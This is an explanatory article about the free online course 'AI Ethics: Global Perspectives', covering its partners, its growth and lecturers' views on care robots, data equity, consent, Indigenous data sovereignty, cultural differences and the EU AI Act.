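# AI Ethics: Global Perspectives, the free online course from the GovLab, NYU and partners

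## What is the course, who made it and how does it work?

AI Ethics: Global Perspectives is a free online course on the ethics of data and artificial intelligence (AI). It consists of recorded lectures, most of them by one or two specialists, each with further material. The Governance Lab (The GovLab), a research centre on data, technology and governance that was then at New York University (NYU), opened the course on 1 February 2021 with partners in New York and Munich and an international network of researchers.

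AI ethics is the study of what harm AI systems can do, who should answer for it, and what rules companies and governments should follow when they build and use them. By 2021, many companies, governments and international bodies had written ethical frameworks for AI. People in the field were debating how to apply these frameworks and whether a framework from one part of the world would suit another, and the course addressed both questions.

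### The partners and their aims

Stefaan Verhulst and Christoph Lütge led the course. Verhulst was chief research and development officer of The GovLab, which he and Beth Simone Noveck had founded in 2012 and which was then part of the NYU Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn. Lütge directed the Munich partner, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), which the Technical University of Munich set up in 2019. Tandon itself was also a partner, as was its Center for Responsible AI (R/AI), which had opened in autumn 2019. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, and Steven Kuyan directed the centre, which ran a research laboratory, a start-up incubator and a programme of teaching material for data scientists, officials and the public.

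The fifth partner, the Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC), is a network of academics and research centres. Eleven experts formed it in April 2020, and it has since grown to more than 34 members, according to IEAI's *Global AI Ethics Consortium* (2025). IEAI's *The Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC) forging ahead* (2021) describes its purpose as moving from abstract theories and guidelines to usable instructions for applying AI ethics. The founding members listed in IEAI's *Launch of the Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC)* include Verhulst, Mark Findlay of Singapore Management University, Ken Ito of the University of Tokyo and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne. Findlay, Ito and Paterson all contributed to the course as lecturers in its first three months. The five partners were closely connected, since three were parts of NYU and the consortium had grown up around the Munich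 institute.

Three of the organisers gave their reasons for the course in the launch announcement, NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Free, online course brings together 20 global experts in the field* (2021). Verhulst wanted education about the ethics of data and AI to keep up with their spreading use, and expected the course to let experts "jointly develop a global understanding of AI." Lütge said that the ethical problems of AI call for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and cultures, and that the course was the consortium's attempt to apply AI ethics instead of only discussing it. Stoyanovich said that people needed a more nuanced understanding of what technology does in society so that they could make AI benefit society.

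These aims conflict a little, because a course in which experts work out a shared view among themselves would not look much like one that teaches the public. The organisers never quite chose between the two, so their descriptions of the audience vary. IEAI's consortium page lists current and future data scientists, policymakers and business leaders. *Free online course on ethics in AI*, from the Technical University of Munich's press office, lists researchers, politicians and company managers, while IEAI's *Free online course "AI Ethics"* lists policymakers, students "and anyone interested".

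### Lectures and live panels

The course is divided into modules, each of which pairs one recorded lecture with supplementary material. The lectures are in English, and the Technical University of Munich describes the supplementary material as podcasts, texts and other videos. At the launch, the partners sorted the modules into three subject groups. "AI applications" covers what happens when organisations such as hospitals or transport authorities use AI. "Data and AI" covers the information that AI systems run on, and "governance frameworks" covers the laws, standards and institutions meant to control them.

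New lectures were to come out in the first week of every month, and anyone could sign up for monthly updates. A lecture can have several parts. The Living Library's *AI Ethics*, a notice in The GovLab's online digest of work on governance, outlines a lecture by Ellen Broad of the Australian National University. She introduces cybernetics (roughly, the study of feedback and control in systems), discusses different ways of thinking about AI ethics, and then combines the two into an approach to design.

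In the first months, the partners added a live online panel to each batch of lectures. Verhulst and Stoyanovich moderated the first, a 60-minute session on 24 February 2021. According to The GovLab's *Improving oversight, asking the right questions, and cultivating diversity in AI systems* (2021), the lecturers spoke about their own fields, the moderators questioned all of them, and The GovLab posted a recording afterwards. When Stoyanovich asked how to improve oversight of AI, Danya Glabau of NYU Tandon pointed to the review boards that vet research on human subjects. Jerry John Kponyo, a telecommunications engineer from Ghana, supported the idea but thought enforcement would be hard without legislation. Idoia Salazar, who co-founded a Spanish observatory on the social effects of AI, preferred to regulate particular uses such as facial recognition.

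Later panels followed the same pattern with small changes. On 22 March, two lecturers took part, Paterson and the Māori data researcher Maui Hudson, and the closing question, about AI and inclusion in Māori communities, came from the audience, according to The GovLab's *Moving beyond data regimes, collective approaches to data, and deriving contextual standards* (2021). The April panel had four speakers and took place on 21 April, the day the European Union published its proposal to regulate AI. One of the speakers, Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica, could therefore comment on the proposal at once, according to The GovLab's *EU's new AI regulation, the use of social robots in care settings* (2021).

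In May, Stoyanovich, previously a moderator, joined the panel to discuss her own lecture, and Lütge replaced her as moderator alongside Verhulst. The GovLab's *Global Perspectives on AI Ethics Panel #4* (2021) lists that session as part of AI Week 2021, a technology festival, which may have brought in listeners who had not signed up for the course. NYU Courant's *Global Perspectives on AI Ethics* (2021), an entry in the events calendar of NYU's mathematics institute, lists a fifth panel for 22 June, the last on record.

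It is unclear how long the lectures run or whether viewers can earn any credential for watching them. The partners' announcements give no running time and mention neither tests nor a certificate. In the European Union's catalogue of digital training, an older entry, Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Ethics*, leaves the assessment type blank and lists "No" for whether the certificate is free. That could mean that a certificate costs money, or that there is none and the field required an answer. The entry also describes the course as both "self-motivated study" and not self-paced, so its fields are weak evidence.

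### From four modules to more than sixty

The partners announced 20 experts at the launch and released four modules in February 2021. Salazar lectured on culture and AI, Kponyo on AI in transport, Glabau on whom AI systems actually help, and Findlay on the data that governments and companies gathered during the COVID-19 pandemic. At four lectures a month, the 20 experts would have been enough to last until June, but the organisers kept recruiting.

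About eighteen months after the launch, Saxena and Verhulst, in *10 learnings from considering AI Ethics through global perspectives*, counted 38 modules by 40 lecturers, some of whom taught in pairs, from more than 20 countries. By 19 December 2022 there were 50 modules, with instructors from 25 countries. The GovLab's *Data Program 2022 Year in Review* (2022) lists 25 new lectures for that year, which implies that the course had about 25 modules at the end of 2021 and grew by roughly two a month in both years. These are all the organisers' own counts, but they are consistent with one another and with the notices of new material. One undated notice, The Living Library's *AI Ethics*, announces three modules in a single week, on hate speech, dentistry and peacebuilding.

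The European Union's catalogue still gives a much lower number. Its current entry, Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Ethics*, lists 19 modules. If the subtraction above is about right, that would fit some point in the second half of 2021 and has been out of date since. The older Digital Skills and Jobs Platform entry also lists 19 modules, but its examples include the lecture on dentistry, which The GovLab lists among the subjects added in 2022, so 19 was already too low. The current entry has new examples, including lectures on art, agriculture and teaching AI governance through games, so someone evidently changed the titles without updating the number.

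Growth after 2022 is harder to track. A copy of IEAI's *Global AI Ethics Consortium* page archived in April 2024 lists "over 60 modules", so the partners had added at least eleven in the sixteen months after The GovLab's count of 50. If the true figure was in the low sixties, the pace had fallen to less than one a month. The version dated 15 January 2025 has the same wording, so either few lectures came out in the nine months between or nobody revised the sentence.

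### UNESCO's working group

At some point the course gained a partner from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The partner, the Information Ethics Working Group, is one of six expert groups in UNESCO's Information for All Programme. It studies the ethical, legal and social side of information technology and is inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. UNESCO's *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)* describes the lectures as a joint offering of the group, GAIEC and The GovLab.

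The people involved already knew each other. Yves Poullet, an emeritus professor at the University of Namur in Belgium who chairs the group, had lectured on profiling for the course and sat on the May 2021 panel. Lütge and Verhulst, who had moderated that panel, are also members of the group. The partnership brought in an international body with members from Jamaica, Qatar, India, Morocco and elsewhere, but it came about among colleagues, so it doesn't show that UNESCO independently judged the course to be good.

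The group contributed a webinar series called "Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI". UNESCO's General Conference adopted the recommendation, an international standard, in November 2021. Its chapters cover areas including data governance, gender equality, education, work and health. UNESCO stresses that it comes with two practical instruments, a readiness assessment and an ethical impact assessment. The series' focus on implementation suited the course, whose founders wanted to move from principles to practice.

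It is not clear when the UNESCO webinar series began, and the group gives no dates, titles or speakers for the individual webinars. The GovLab's posts from spring 2021 and its December 2022 review name only the five founding partners, though the review also mentions "a collection of webinar series" alongside the 50 modules. The UNESCO webinars most likely started between the adoption of the recommendation and the end of 2022. The working group was already active on the subject by 20 April 2022, when it held an online session on how to implement the recommendation, with 125 experts and other participants, according to the Jamaica National Commission for UNESCO's *Brainstorming on the implementation of UNESCO's AI Ethics recommendation*. Verhulst gave a talk there on implementation at the local level, but nothing links the session to the course.

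### Is the course still running?

The most recent dated mention of the course by one of its organisers is the IEAI page of January 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Ethics*, a listing in a directory of civic technology projects, links to the course site and was last changed on 12 November 2025, but it gives the project's status as "N/A". The GovLab's *AI Ethics*, the centre's project page, gives the launch date and the partners but not the number of modules. The most recent dated report of specific new lectures seems to be the December 2022 review.

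The GovLab has moved to Northeastern University in Boston and appears to have shifted its attention away from the course. None of the titles and summaries it posted on its blog between mid-June and early November 2026 mentions AI Ethics: Global Perspectives, though several deal with subjects the course's lecturers had taken up, such as Indigenous data and technology for peacebuilding. In September 2026 the centre announced a different free course with two other organisations, which teaches public servants to use AI when they consult citizens. Whether the older lectures are still online in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

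## What does the course teach about particular uses of AI and the data behind them?

The early lecturers on particular uses of AI mostly asked whom a system serves and who has a say in its design. Those who lectured on data agreed that people have too little protection but disagreed about the remedy. The main written account of these arguments is the GovLab's summaries of the first four live panels. The summaries give only the main points, but several panellists also wrote papers or gave talks on the same subjects.

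### Transport, health care and peacebuilding

Jerry John Kponyo, an associate professor at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, lectured on how AI can shorten journeys and make transport safer. According to The GovLab, he warned at the February 2021 panel that many traffic systems learn from historical records that may be out of date or biased. *The Many Facets of Data Equity*, a 2021 paper by Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, describes a similar bias in StreetBump, a phone app that reported potholes in Boston. Better-off residents were more likely to own smartphones and install the app, so the reports would have missed many streets in poorer neighbourhoods. The city corrected for this by sending its own crews there with the app.

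Kponyo also warned of "electronic policing", in which somebody exploits information about transport users. This risk makes poor data harder to fix, because a city that wants more complete and current traffic data has to record more of people's movements, which creates more information to misuse.

Danya Glabau, director of science and technology studies at NYU Tandon, presented evidence in her module "AI for whom?" that AI systems do not always help their intended users, according to NYU Tandon's *Free, online course brings together 20 global experts* (2021). On the panel she took her examples from health care, where popular uses include detecting risks and scheduling appointments. She asked whether hospitals adopt AI "only to save money and time" or consider whole patients, including the communities and infrastructure around them. For instance, a scheduling system could fill every slot in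 a clinic's day and still be useless to a patient whose only bus arrives at noon, and a hospital that tracked only empty slots would not detect the problem.

Glabau wanted designers to consult more widely, including with community organisers and ethicists. She also suggested review boards that would ask, as reviewers in clinical research do, who bears the risk and who benefits. She thought that asking such questions about algorithms early in the research "would go a long way". Maxime Ducret of the University of Lyon and Carl Mörch of the FARI AI Institute for the Common Good later covered dentistry in "How Your Teeth, Your Smile and AI Ethics are Related".

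A field's existing rules are of limited use for AI if they weren't designed with it in mind. In "Ethics in AI for Peace", Branka Panic of the organisation AI for Peace discussed technical, legal and ethical questions that go beyond peacebuilders' existing ethics frameworks, according to The Living Library.

### Care robots

At the April 2021 panel, Shannon Vallor, who held a chair in data and AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, said that "carebots", social robots that help look after people, do not care. TUM's *Online course series „AI Ethics“* lists a module titled "Do carebots care?", which is almost certainly hers.

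According to The GovLab, she gave two reasons for caution. Care facilities are unpredictable, and AI was not yet good enough to cope with that. More importantly, robots did not understand human relationships and emotions, so they might not respond to a patient as a human carer would. The first concern was about the technology of 2021 and weakens as robots improve, but the second is harder to settle because a robot might learn to respond well without caring about anyone.

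Vallor thought care robots could give patients more independence and relieve overstretched carers, provided the robots extended what people can do instead of replacing them. But she did not think anyone should trust the robots, because trust, on her account, means putting something we care about in the hands of someone who can care for it. A patient can therefore trust "socio-technical systems, of which machines can be one part", such as a care home with its staff and rules, but not the robot alone. When people say they trust a lift or a bridge, Vallor would presumably call that reliance.

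In an older paper, *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) argued that looking after someone has moral value for the carer, and that robots could deprive people of that value or, in other settings, help tired carers to keep going. Her argument does not depend on how good the robots are. If she is right, a very capable robot might do more harm than a clumsy one, because a family would have less reason to do any of the caring itself.

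Her main recommendation was that the design of robots be "participatory and driven by the people who are going to be affected", and sensitive to cultural differences in how people want to relate to machines. Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, still asks whether robots can care well, and notes that some scholars expect robots to replace human carers while others expect robots to support them.

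### Content moderation

Serge Abiteboul, a senior researcher at the French Institute for Research in Computer Science and Automation, spoke about how social media companies find and remove harmful posts. People cannot read everything that users post, so companies use algorithms, but slang and humour make posts ambiguous. He also pointed out that harmful content has no clear boundaries. Countries interpret freedom of speech differently, there are no standard procedures for moderation, and companies are rarely responsible for what users post, especially in the United States.

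The lack of a definition matters more than the ambiguity of language. To train a moderation system, a company usually needs examples that people have labelled as harmful or acceptable. If the labellers disagree about what counts as harmful, the system will reproduce some mixture of their views, and the company will have no agreed standard for measuring the system's errors. Abiteboul said in 2021 that algorithms were "getting better, but they are not perfect". Even large improvements since then would not settle what people should be allowed to say.

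He also complained that companies keep their processes "very opaque". Outsiders therefore cannot easily find out which definition a company uses or how often it makes mistakes by its own standard. He still thought AI could help moderators. Maha Jouini of the African Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology taught a later module, "AI Ethics and Hate Speech", which covered the subject in the Middle East and North Africa.

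### Consent, collective rights and profiling

Richard Benjamins of Telefónica said at the April panel that most AI systems today are "completely data driven", so it matters who may use the data and for what. In many countries the law leaves much of this to individual consent. Jeannie Paterson, a professor of law at the University of Melbourne and co-director of its Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, argued that consent protects consumers poorly.

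Her argument, as summarised in The GovLab's *Moving beyond data regimes, collective approaches to data* (2021), began with targeted advertising. If companies show people only certain products, their choices narrow, and each person risks becoming "some sort of replica of the data". The harm is greater where people get essential services such as housing or medical care through the market, because companies can then use predictions to decide who receives them. Under data protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people must decide about their own data, but they do not understand the consequences of giving it away. Focusing on individual choice also distracts from what companies owe people, which in her view includes using data fairly and in line with reasonable social expectations.

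The point about companies' duties is stronger than the point about understanding. Better explanations might help people understand what they agree to, but a well-informed person who needs a flat still has little power to refuse a landlord's terms. The GDPR does go beyond consent by giving people a right to see information about themselves, which Jagadish and colleagues regard as a more substantial step than privacy policies.

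Maui Hudson, a researcher at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, wanted to move some of the decisions from individuals to communities. He works on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and resources. In *Māori Data Sovereignty*, Hudson (2018) contrasts this with ordinary data sovereignty, which subjects data to the laws of the nation that stores it. Indigenous data sovereignty instead applies the laws of the nation the data comes from, including tribal nations. If a company copied data about a Māori tribe to a server in another country, the tribe would still have a say over it.

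On the panel, Hudson said that the New Zealand government had been sharing data sets with commercial users and multinational corporations. He worried that the companies' analysis would affect which resources Indigenous communities could get. He proposed giving data rights to a community as a group, so that each member would not have to make an informed decision alone. This deals with a gap in individual consent, because a company can use data about relatives or neighbours to draw conclusions about a person who refused to share anything. But somebody has to exercise a collective right, and members may disagree about a particular use of the data.

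It is also hard to say how far such a right should reach once a company has trained a model. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, which is not part of the course, covers Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, whose training data included samples of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Students have to consider whether Māori principles would have required OpenAI to train the model in New Zealand, and what should happen to the finished model. Hudson emphasised skills, and said that AI would benefit Māori communities only if they had the capacity to make it useful for their own purposes.

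In "Profiling in the Age of AI", Yves Poullet, co-chairman of the Namur Digital Institute in Belgium, discussed systems that sort people by predicted traits or behaviour. According to The GovLab, he told the May 2021 panel that AI adds individual and collective risks to profiling and so threatens democracy and social justice. His examples were surveillance, discrimination against home-buyers and facial recognition by the police, which he said had led to wrongful accusations in the United States. He also thought profiling favours large companies, because those with more data have more powerful algorithms. He supported continuing third-party assessment of high-risk systems, as the EU's proposed AI regulation required.

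### Is algorithmic bias a data problem?

Ken Ito, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies, said that algorithmic bias is "fundamentally" a data bias problem. Each data point affects an algorithm's output, he said, just as each small fluctuation in sound contributes to a finished piece of music. He therefore wanted a neutral third party with no interest in profit to evaluate the original data set, and he wanted every statistic in it to be "precisely measured, announced, and overcome".

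Ito's claim fits some well-known failures, such as Amazon's software for screening job applicants. Amazon trained the model on data about its existing employees, who were mostly men, and it classified most women as unsuitable. Amazon cancelled the project before launch. Jagadish and colleagues present this as a case of poor representation in the data, and add that discrimination had kept the few women at the company from doing as well as they could have.

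But bias can also enter elsewhere. In lecture slides, Stoyanovich (2023) uses an older division into pre-existing bias, which comes from society, technical bias, which comes from the system's properties, and emergent bias, which comes from how people use the system. When a listener asked about conversational AI at the May 2021 panel, she gave the example of a system that might draw a conclusion from a blind person not looking at the camera. Even if the recording were accurate, it would be a mistake to treat the direction of the person's gaze as relevant.

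Julia Stoyanovich, whose module was "Building Data Equity Systems", wanted AI systems to provide equal outcomes rather than equal treatment. Argonne National Laboratory's abstract of a talk with the same title defines equity as treating people differently, according to their endowments and needs, so that outcomes are equal. The argument for equity is that identical treatment can preserve an old injustice. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) makes the same objection to formal equality, the rule that like cases deserve like treatment, and argues for a test that takes historical disadvantage into account.

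Jagadish and colleagues divide data equity into four parts:

- **Representation equity** is about who appears in the data. Police records contain more minor drug offences from heavily policed areas, so using the records to decide where to send police can repeat the pattern.
- **Feature equity** is about which facts the data includes. Eviction records usually leave out race and gender, which makes unequal treatment hard to detect.
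- **Access equity** is about who can see and understand the data and the models. A company knows about all its customers, while each customer knows only about their own dealings with it.
- **Outcome equity** is about what happens after a system goes into use. Boston planned bus routes that were both more efficient and more equitable, but families rejected them because they disrupted their schedules.

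*Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) calls this scheme foundational and describes how the World Economic Forum arranged similar ideas by stage in 2023, from collecting data to using a finished system. The scheme's creators warn that work on data equity may celebrate difference without seriously challenging inequality. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) likewise holds that more accurate and representative data only partly serves equity, and that developers should first ask whether to start a project. On the panel, Stoyanovich similarly said that technologists should be responsible for asking whether they should build a system.

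Lecturers used the COVID-19 pandemic as a case in which withholding data could also do harm. Mark Findlay, director of the Centre for AI and Data Governance at Singapore Management University, reviewed the discrimination, lack of transparency and neglect of individual rights that came with pandemic technologies and mass data collection. Nuria Oliver, co-founder and scientific director of the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, described a more hopeful case in "Data Science against COVID-19: The Valencian Experience". Her team formed in March 2020 to advise policymakers in the Spanish region. According to The Living Library, it modelled people's movements and the spread of the disease, predicted how common it would be, and ran one of the world's largest online citizen surveys on COVID-19.

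Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich (2020), in *The Future of Privacy is Data Equity*, suggest a compromise for emergencies, which they compare to a fire alarm. Whoever releases data could take an approved shortcut, but would have to state that they had evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms, and agree to an investigation afterwards.

### A lender or landlord who scores applicants

Paterson warned that using predictions to decide "who can repay a loan" or "who is a good tenant" could lead to widespread discrimination. The following comparison, which none of the lecturers made, applies the positions of Paterson, Ito and Stoyanovich to an invented lender.

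Suppose the lender trains a model on past borrowers and uses its scores to set interest rates. An applicant wants $1,000 for a year and will be able to pay back $1,200. At 10% interest she would owe $1,100, which she could repay. But many earlier borrowers from her neighbourhood defaulted, so the model gives her a low score and the lender charges 40%. She owes $1,400 and defaults. The default goes on her record and lowers her next score. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) calls this a snowball effect.

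Paterson would look at how the lender got and used the data. The applicant probably signed a consent form, but she could not foresee what the lender would infer from her information, and refusing might have meant no loan. Paterson would require the lender to use data fairly whatever the applicant signed, which might rule out scoring her by her neighbours' defaults. In a later talk, summarised in the University of Oslo's *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson*, she also argued that AI products for the home, and for access to related services, may need closer scrutiny. The standard of "reasonable social expectations" is the weak point, because a lender could reply that customers expect it to use whatever predicts repayment.

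Ito would have a neutral third party examine the training data. The examiners might find defaults recorded under the wrong names, or too few borrowers from some groups for reliable predictions. Correcting these faults would help people, and the examiners' independence matters because the lender may have little reason to look for them. But this applicant's default was recorded accurately. The data also can't show that she would have repaid at 10%, because nobody offered her that loan. Even if the examiners approved every entry, the model would still give her a low score. Ito also said that statistics should be "overcome" as well as measured, which could mean correcting for the causes of a difference, but the GovLab's summary describes his remedy as monitoring and evaluating data sets.

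Stoyanovich told the panel that the goal of equity should be part of "the objectives of computation". The lender might then use the model to estimate the terms on which an applicant could repay, as well as how likely people like her are to default. It would also have to follow borrowers after the decision, which would let it see that its high rates were causing some of the defaults. Applicants would need a way to contest their scores. Jagadish and colleagues regard American credit scores as a starting point for this, because people can see what creditors have reported about them and challenge errors. They think most other data-driven systems are much worse in this respect.

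A landlord's tenant scores raise the same problems. They can also be hard to check, because if they are based on eviction records that omit race and gender, even a careful landlord cannot easily tell whether they disadvantage some groups. Stoyanovich's approach would require someone to collect that information to check the scores, but not use it to choose tenants.

In a paper published a month after the panel, Stoyanovich, Arif Khan and Manis accept that banks need customers who will repay, "not customers who would repay their loans were their unlucky circumstances different". For loans they favour ignoring irrelevant traits such as race and gender, and checking that a score is equally accurate for different groups, rather than giving everyone the same loan. That is closer to equal treatment than Stoyanovich's panel remarks suggest. In the invented case there is no conflict, because a 10%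 loan suits both the lender and the applicant. But an applicant who could pay back only $900 would default even at zero interest. An equal outcome would then require money from elsewhere, such as a public subsidy, and changing the data or the model would not settle who should pay.

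## How does the course handle differences between cultures, countries and laws?

When the partners launched the course, critics were already complaining that people in a few rich countries wrote most of the guidance on AI ethics. In *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, Gupta and Heath agreed that the field needs some international definitions, but warned that without wider representation these would reflect the views of North America and northwestern Europe. They argued that "fairness" and "privacy" mean different things in different places, so standards that overlook this could be useless everywhere or even lead to more biased systems.

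The figures support the complaint about who writes the guidance. Jobin and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines. US organisations had issued 20 and UK organisations 14, together about 40%. Japan came next with four, and no African or South American country appeared except through international bodies. ORF America's *Reframing AI Governance with LMIC-Led Leadership* puts India's share of publications on AI ethics at 0.5%.

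It is harder to tell whether guidance from elsewhere would differ much. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) also found the most principles in Europe and North America, but it identified 11 that recur on most continents, including transparency, privacy and fairness. That could mean that much of the world agrees, or that organisations copy one another's vocabulary, as the G20 group of large economies did when it drew its principles from those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

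Dotan (2022), in *Global AI Ethics*, gives examples of differences that the common vocabulary can hide. Many guidelines protect individuals' right to make their own decisions, for instance about medical treatment, but in many African cultures family members and authority figures take part in such decisions. In Myanmar, military officials used Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims. The platform's designers came from countries with a free press, but people in Myanmar had few independent sources to check the posts against. Only the medical example depends on a difference in values, since Facebook could have done the same harm in any country with a censored press, whatever its people believed.

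### Culture, access and influence

In her lecture "Alexa vs Alice: Cultural Perspectives on the Impact of AI", Idoia Salazar argued, according to NYU Tandon, that AI developers need to identify the cultural, geographical and temporal aspects of their systems precisely. Time matters because customs and laws change, and a system that suits a place when it is introduced may not suit it ten years later.

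At the May 2021 panel, Verhulst asked Fabro Steibel and Celina Bottino, of the Institute for Technology & Society of Rio de Janeiro, how approaches to AI ethics differ between the Global North and the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). Steibel said that the North concentrates on principles, ethics and use, and the South on access, inclusion and education. In the South, he said, 30–40% of people are not connected to the internet. He wanted governments to "connect them, protect them", and to give them back the data they produce, as assets.

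The order matters because people start producing data as soon as they go online. Steibel said that countries in the South already generate a great deal of data but lack the rules or the enforcement to use it properly. The European Union had strong frameworks for sharing data and moving it between services, he said, while the South had some basic principles of data protection but few developed instruments. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) still finds a gap, with average scores of 55 for countries of the North and 27 for countries of the South, and reports that binding protections remain scarce in the South even as governance expands.

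Bottino was more concerned with influence. According to The GovLab, she said that countries in the South are generally "consumers, rather than producers of AI technology" and so risk being at a disadvantage because nobody takes their perspective into account. She had argued this more fully in Munich that March. IEAI's *Including the Perspectives of Global South in the Research of AI Governance* (2021) reports that she wanted research from the South to help shape common global standards and universities to work with others to monitor whether AI systems are fair and accurate.

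The three positions are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If the main difference is access, as Steibel suggested, it should shrink as countries get richer and more people go online. The cultural differences Salazar described could remain, and so could Bottino's problem, since a country where everyone is online may still buy all its AI from abroad. Better access alone could even make that problem worse by increasing the number of people who depend on foreign systems.

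Verhulst's own module covered AI localism, a term he and the sociologist Mona Sloane coined for the governance of AI by cities and other local authorities. *'AI Localism' Course Module*, a notice from the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, says that he used local examples from fields such as housing, energy, education and social care, and discussed how cities can make their use of AI transparent to residents. Marta Galceran of CIDOB lectured on the ethical principles that cities promote for AI, according to CIDOB's *Trustworthy Cities*.

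At the March panel, Stoyanovich pointed out that ethical norms vary between regions, cultures and jurisdictions, and asked how the speakers would unify standards for AI. Jeannie Paterson replied that people interpret ethical frameworks inconsistently. She too recommended AI localism, because it avoids a single framework for everyone and lets people take part in deciding what technology is for. Her reply gives a reason to doubt that standards should be unified, but doesn't explain how to unify them.

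Localism conflicts with Bottino's hope for common standards, and her point about consumers also shows localism's limits. A city can refuse to buy a system or attach conditions to the contract, but a small city has little influence over how a foreign company designs its products and may not know which conditions to ask for. Bottino said that Brazilian policymakers struggled to form concrete policies because they lacked an understanding of the technology. *On the need for a global AI ethics* (Lundgren, Catena and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI ethics is already too often "overly localised", given that AI affects the whole world, though in varied ways.

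### Two practical methods

Cansu Canca and Ellen Broad taught methods for putting ethics into practice. Canca founded and directs the AI Ethics Lab, which developed the Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) model in 2018. She wanted ethical work to take place throughout a project, replacing what the lab calls "ethics policing", in which reviewers approve or reject the project. AI Ethics Lab's *THE PiE MODEL* compares ethical questions to puzzles, because people often do not know the right answer at the start and have to work it out.

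The model has four parts, which AI Ethics Lab's *THE PiE MODEL: Services for AI Ethics* sets out in detail:

1. For the roadmap, the lab examines an organisation's procedures, projects and skills, and draws up a plan that puts its ethical needs in order of priority.
2. For the strategy, the organisation identifies its values, derives principles from them and appoints people to apply them. It also records its decisions so that they can serve as precedents.
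3. For the analysis, ethicists use a tool called the Box to find the ethical risks and opportunities of a particular product. They can then work with developers or managers on the options.
4. For the training, developers, managers and the people who use the system at work learn to notice ethical problems themselves.

The precedents are sensible, because without them a company could decide the same question differently each time. But the lab sells these services, and its descriptions include no results from organisations that have used them. The model also leaves the choice of values largely to the organisation. That makes it easy to use in any country, but a company could follow every step and still overlook the values of its customers abroad.

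The best guide to the method in Broad's lecture on cybernetics and design is the work of the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, where Broad taught, because the Living Library's outline of the lecture gives no procedure like Canca's. The school's *The new cybernetics* describes the central idea as steering a technological object, with people and the environment in the same loop. The usual simple example is a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Designers of an AI system would first decide which people and surroundings belong to the system, then observe how the AI affects them and use what they learned to change it.

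The ANU School of Cybernetics also draws on ideas from outside the West. Its *What is cybernetics?* (2023) counts Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander understandings of complexity as part of the field. The school presents the Brewarrina fish traps, for example, as a technical system built to last tens of thousands of years. Indigenous Australians used the traps continuously until colonisation disrupted their way of life in the 1930s.

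Dotan takes an example from Angie Abdilla and colleagues, who work on Indigenous approaches to AI. It helps to compare the two methods, though neither lecturer is known to have used it. In some Aboriginal traditions, people must avoid speaking or exchanging goods with their in-laws, so a smart fridge that shared food between households could cause a forbidden exchange with a mother-in-law. Canca's analysis covers society as well as technology, so it could reveal the problem before the fridge went on sale, but only if somebody involved knew about the custom. The lab's list of sessions mentions ethicists, developers, managers and the staff who deploy a system, but not the people it affects, although its user-experience sessions might include them. Designers who followed the cybernetic approach would treat the family as part of the system and could learn about the custom from the family's complaints,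 but only after the fridge had done some harm. Both methods work better if Aboriginal people help with the design.

### The EU's draft law and what became of it

The lecturers' comments on the EU's 2021 proposal to regulate AI are among the most dated material from the course. At the April panel, Richard Benjamins said there was now "a specified process companies and governments must follow" before they could put a high-risk AI system on the market. According to The GovLab, he expected the proposal to affect such systems significantly. He also warned that a system that keeps learning unsupervised after release might do something nobody had foreseen.

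In May, Yves Poullet approved of the proposal's basic idea that AI systems should be treated according to their risk. He called it "quite new" that outsiders would assess high-risk systems such as facial recognition both beforehand and continuously.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and kept the division by risk. The Act counts systems as high-risk if they are used in certain products, such as medical devices, or for sensitive purposes in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data and look for bias in it, and keep technical documentation and logs. They must also give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, they must show through a conformity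 assessment that it meets these requirements.

Benjamins' description of the law was therefore right, but Poullet's was too broad. The Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive purposes. Biometric systems, including facial recognition, can need an outside assessor, but a provider that follows the official technical standards may avoid one. Products such as medical devices often need outside assessment under their own safety laws. The Act is stricter than Poullet's account in one respect, because it bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with narrow exceptions.

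Companies do not have to comply with most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. The rules for sensitive purposes were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, partly because companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The duties, including risk management and human oversight, stayed the same, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only given itself more time.

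Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. On 2 December 2026, new bans began on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the "significant impact" that Benjamins predicted for high-risk systems will be hard to judge before 2028.

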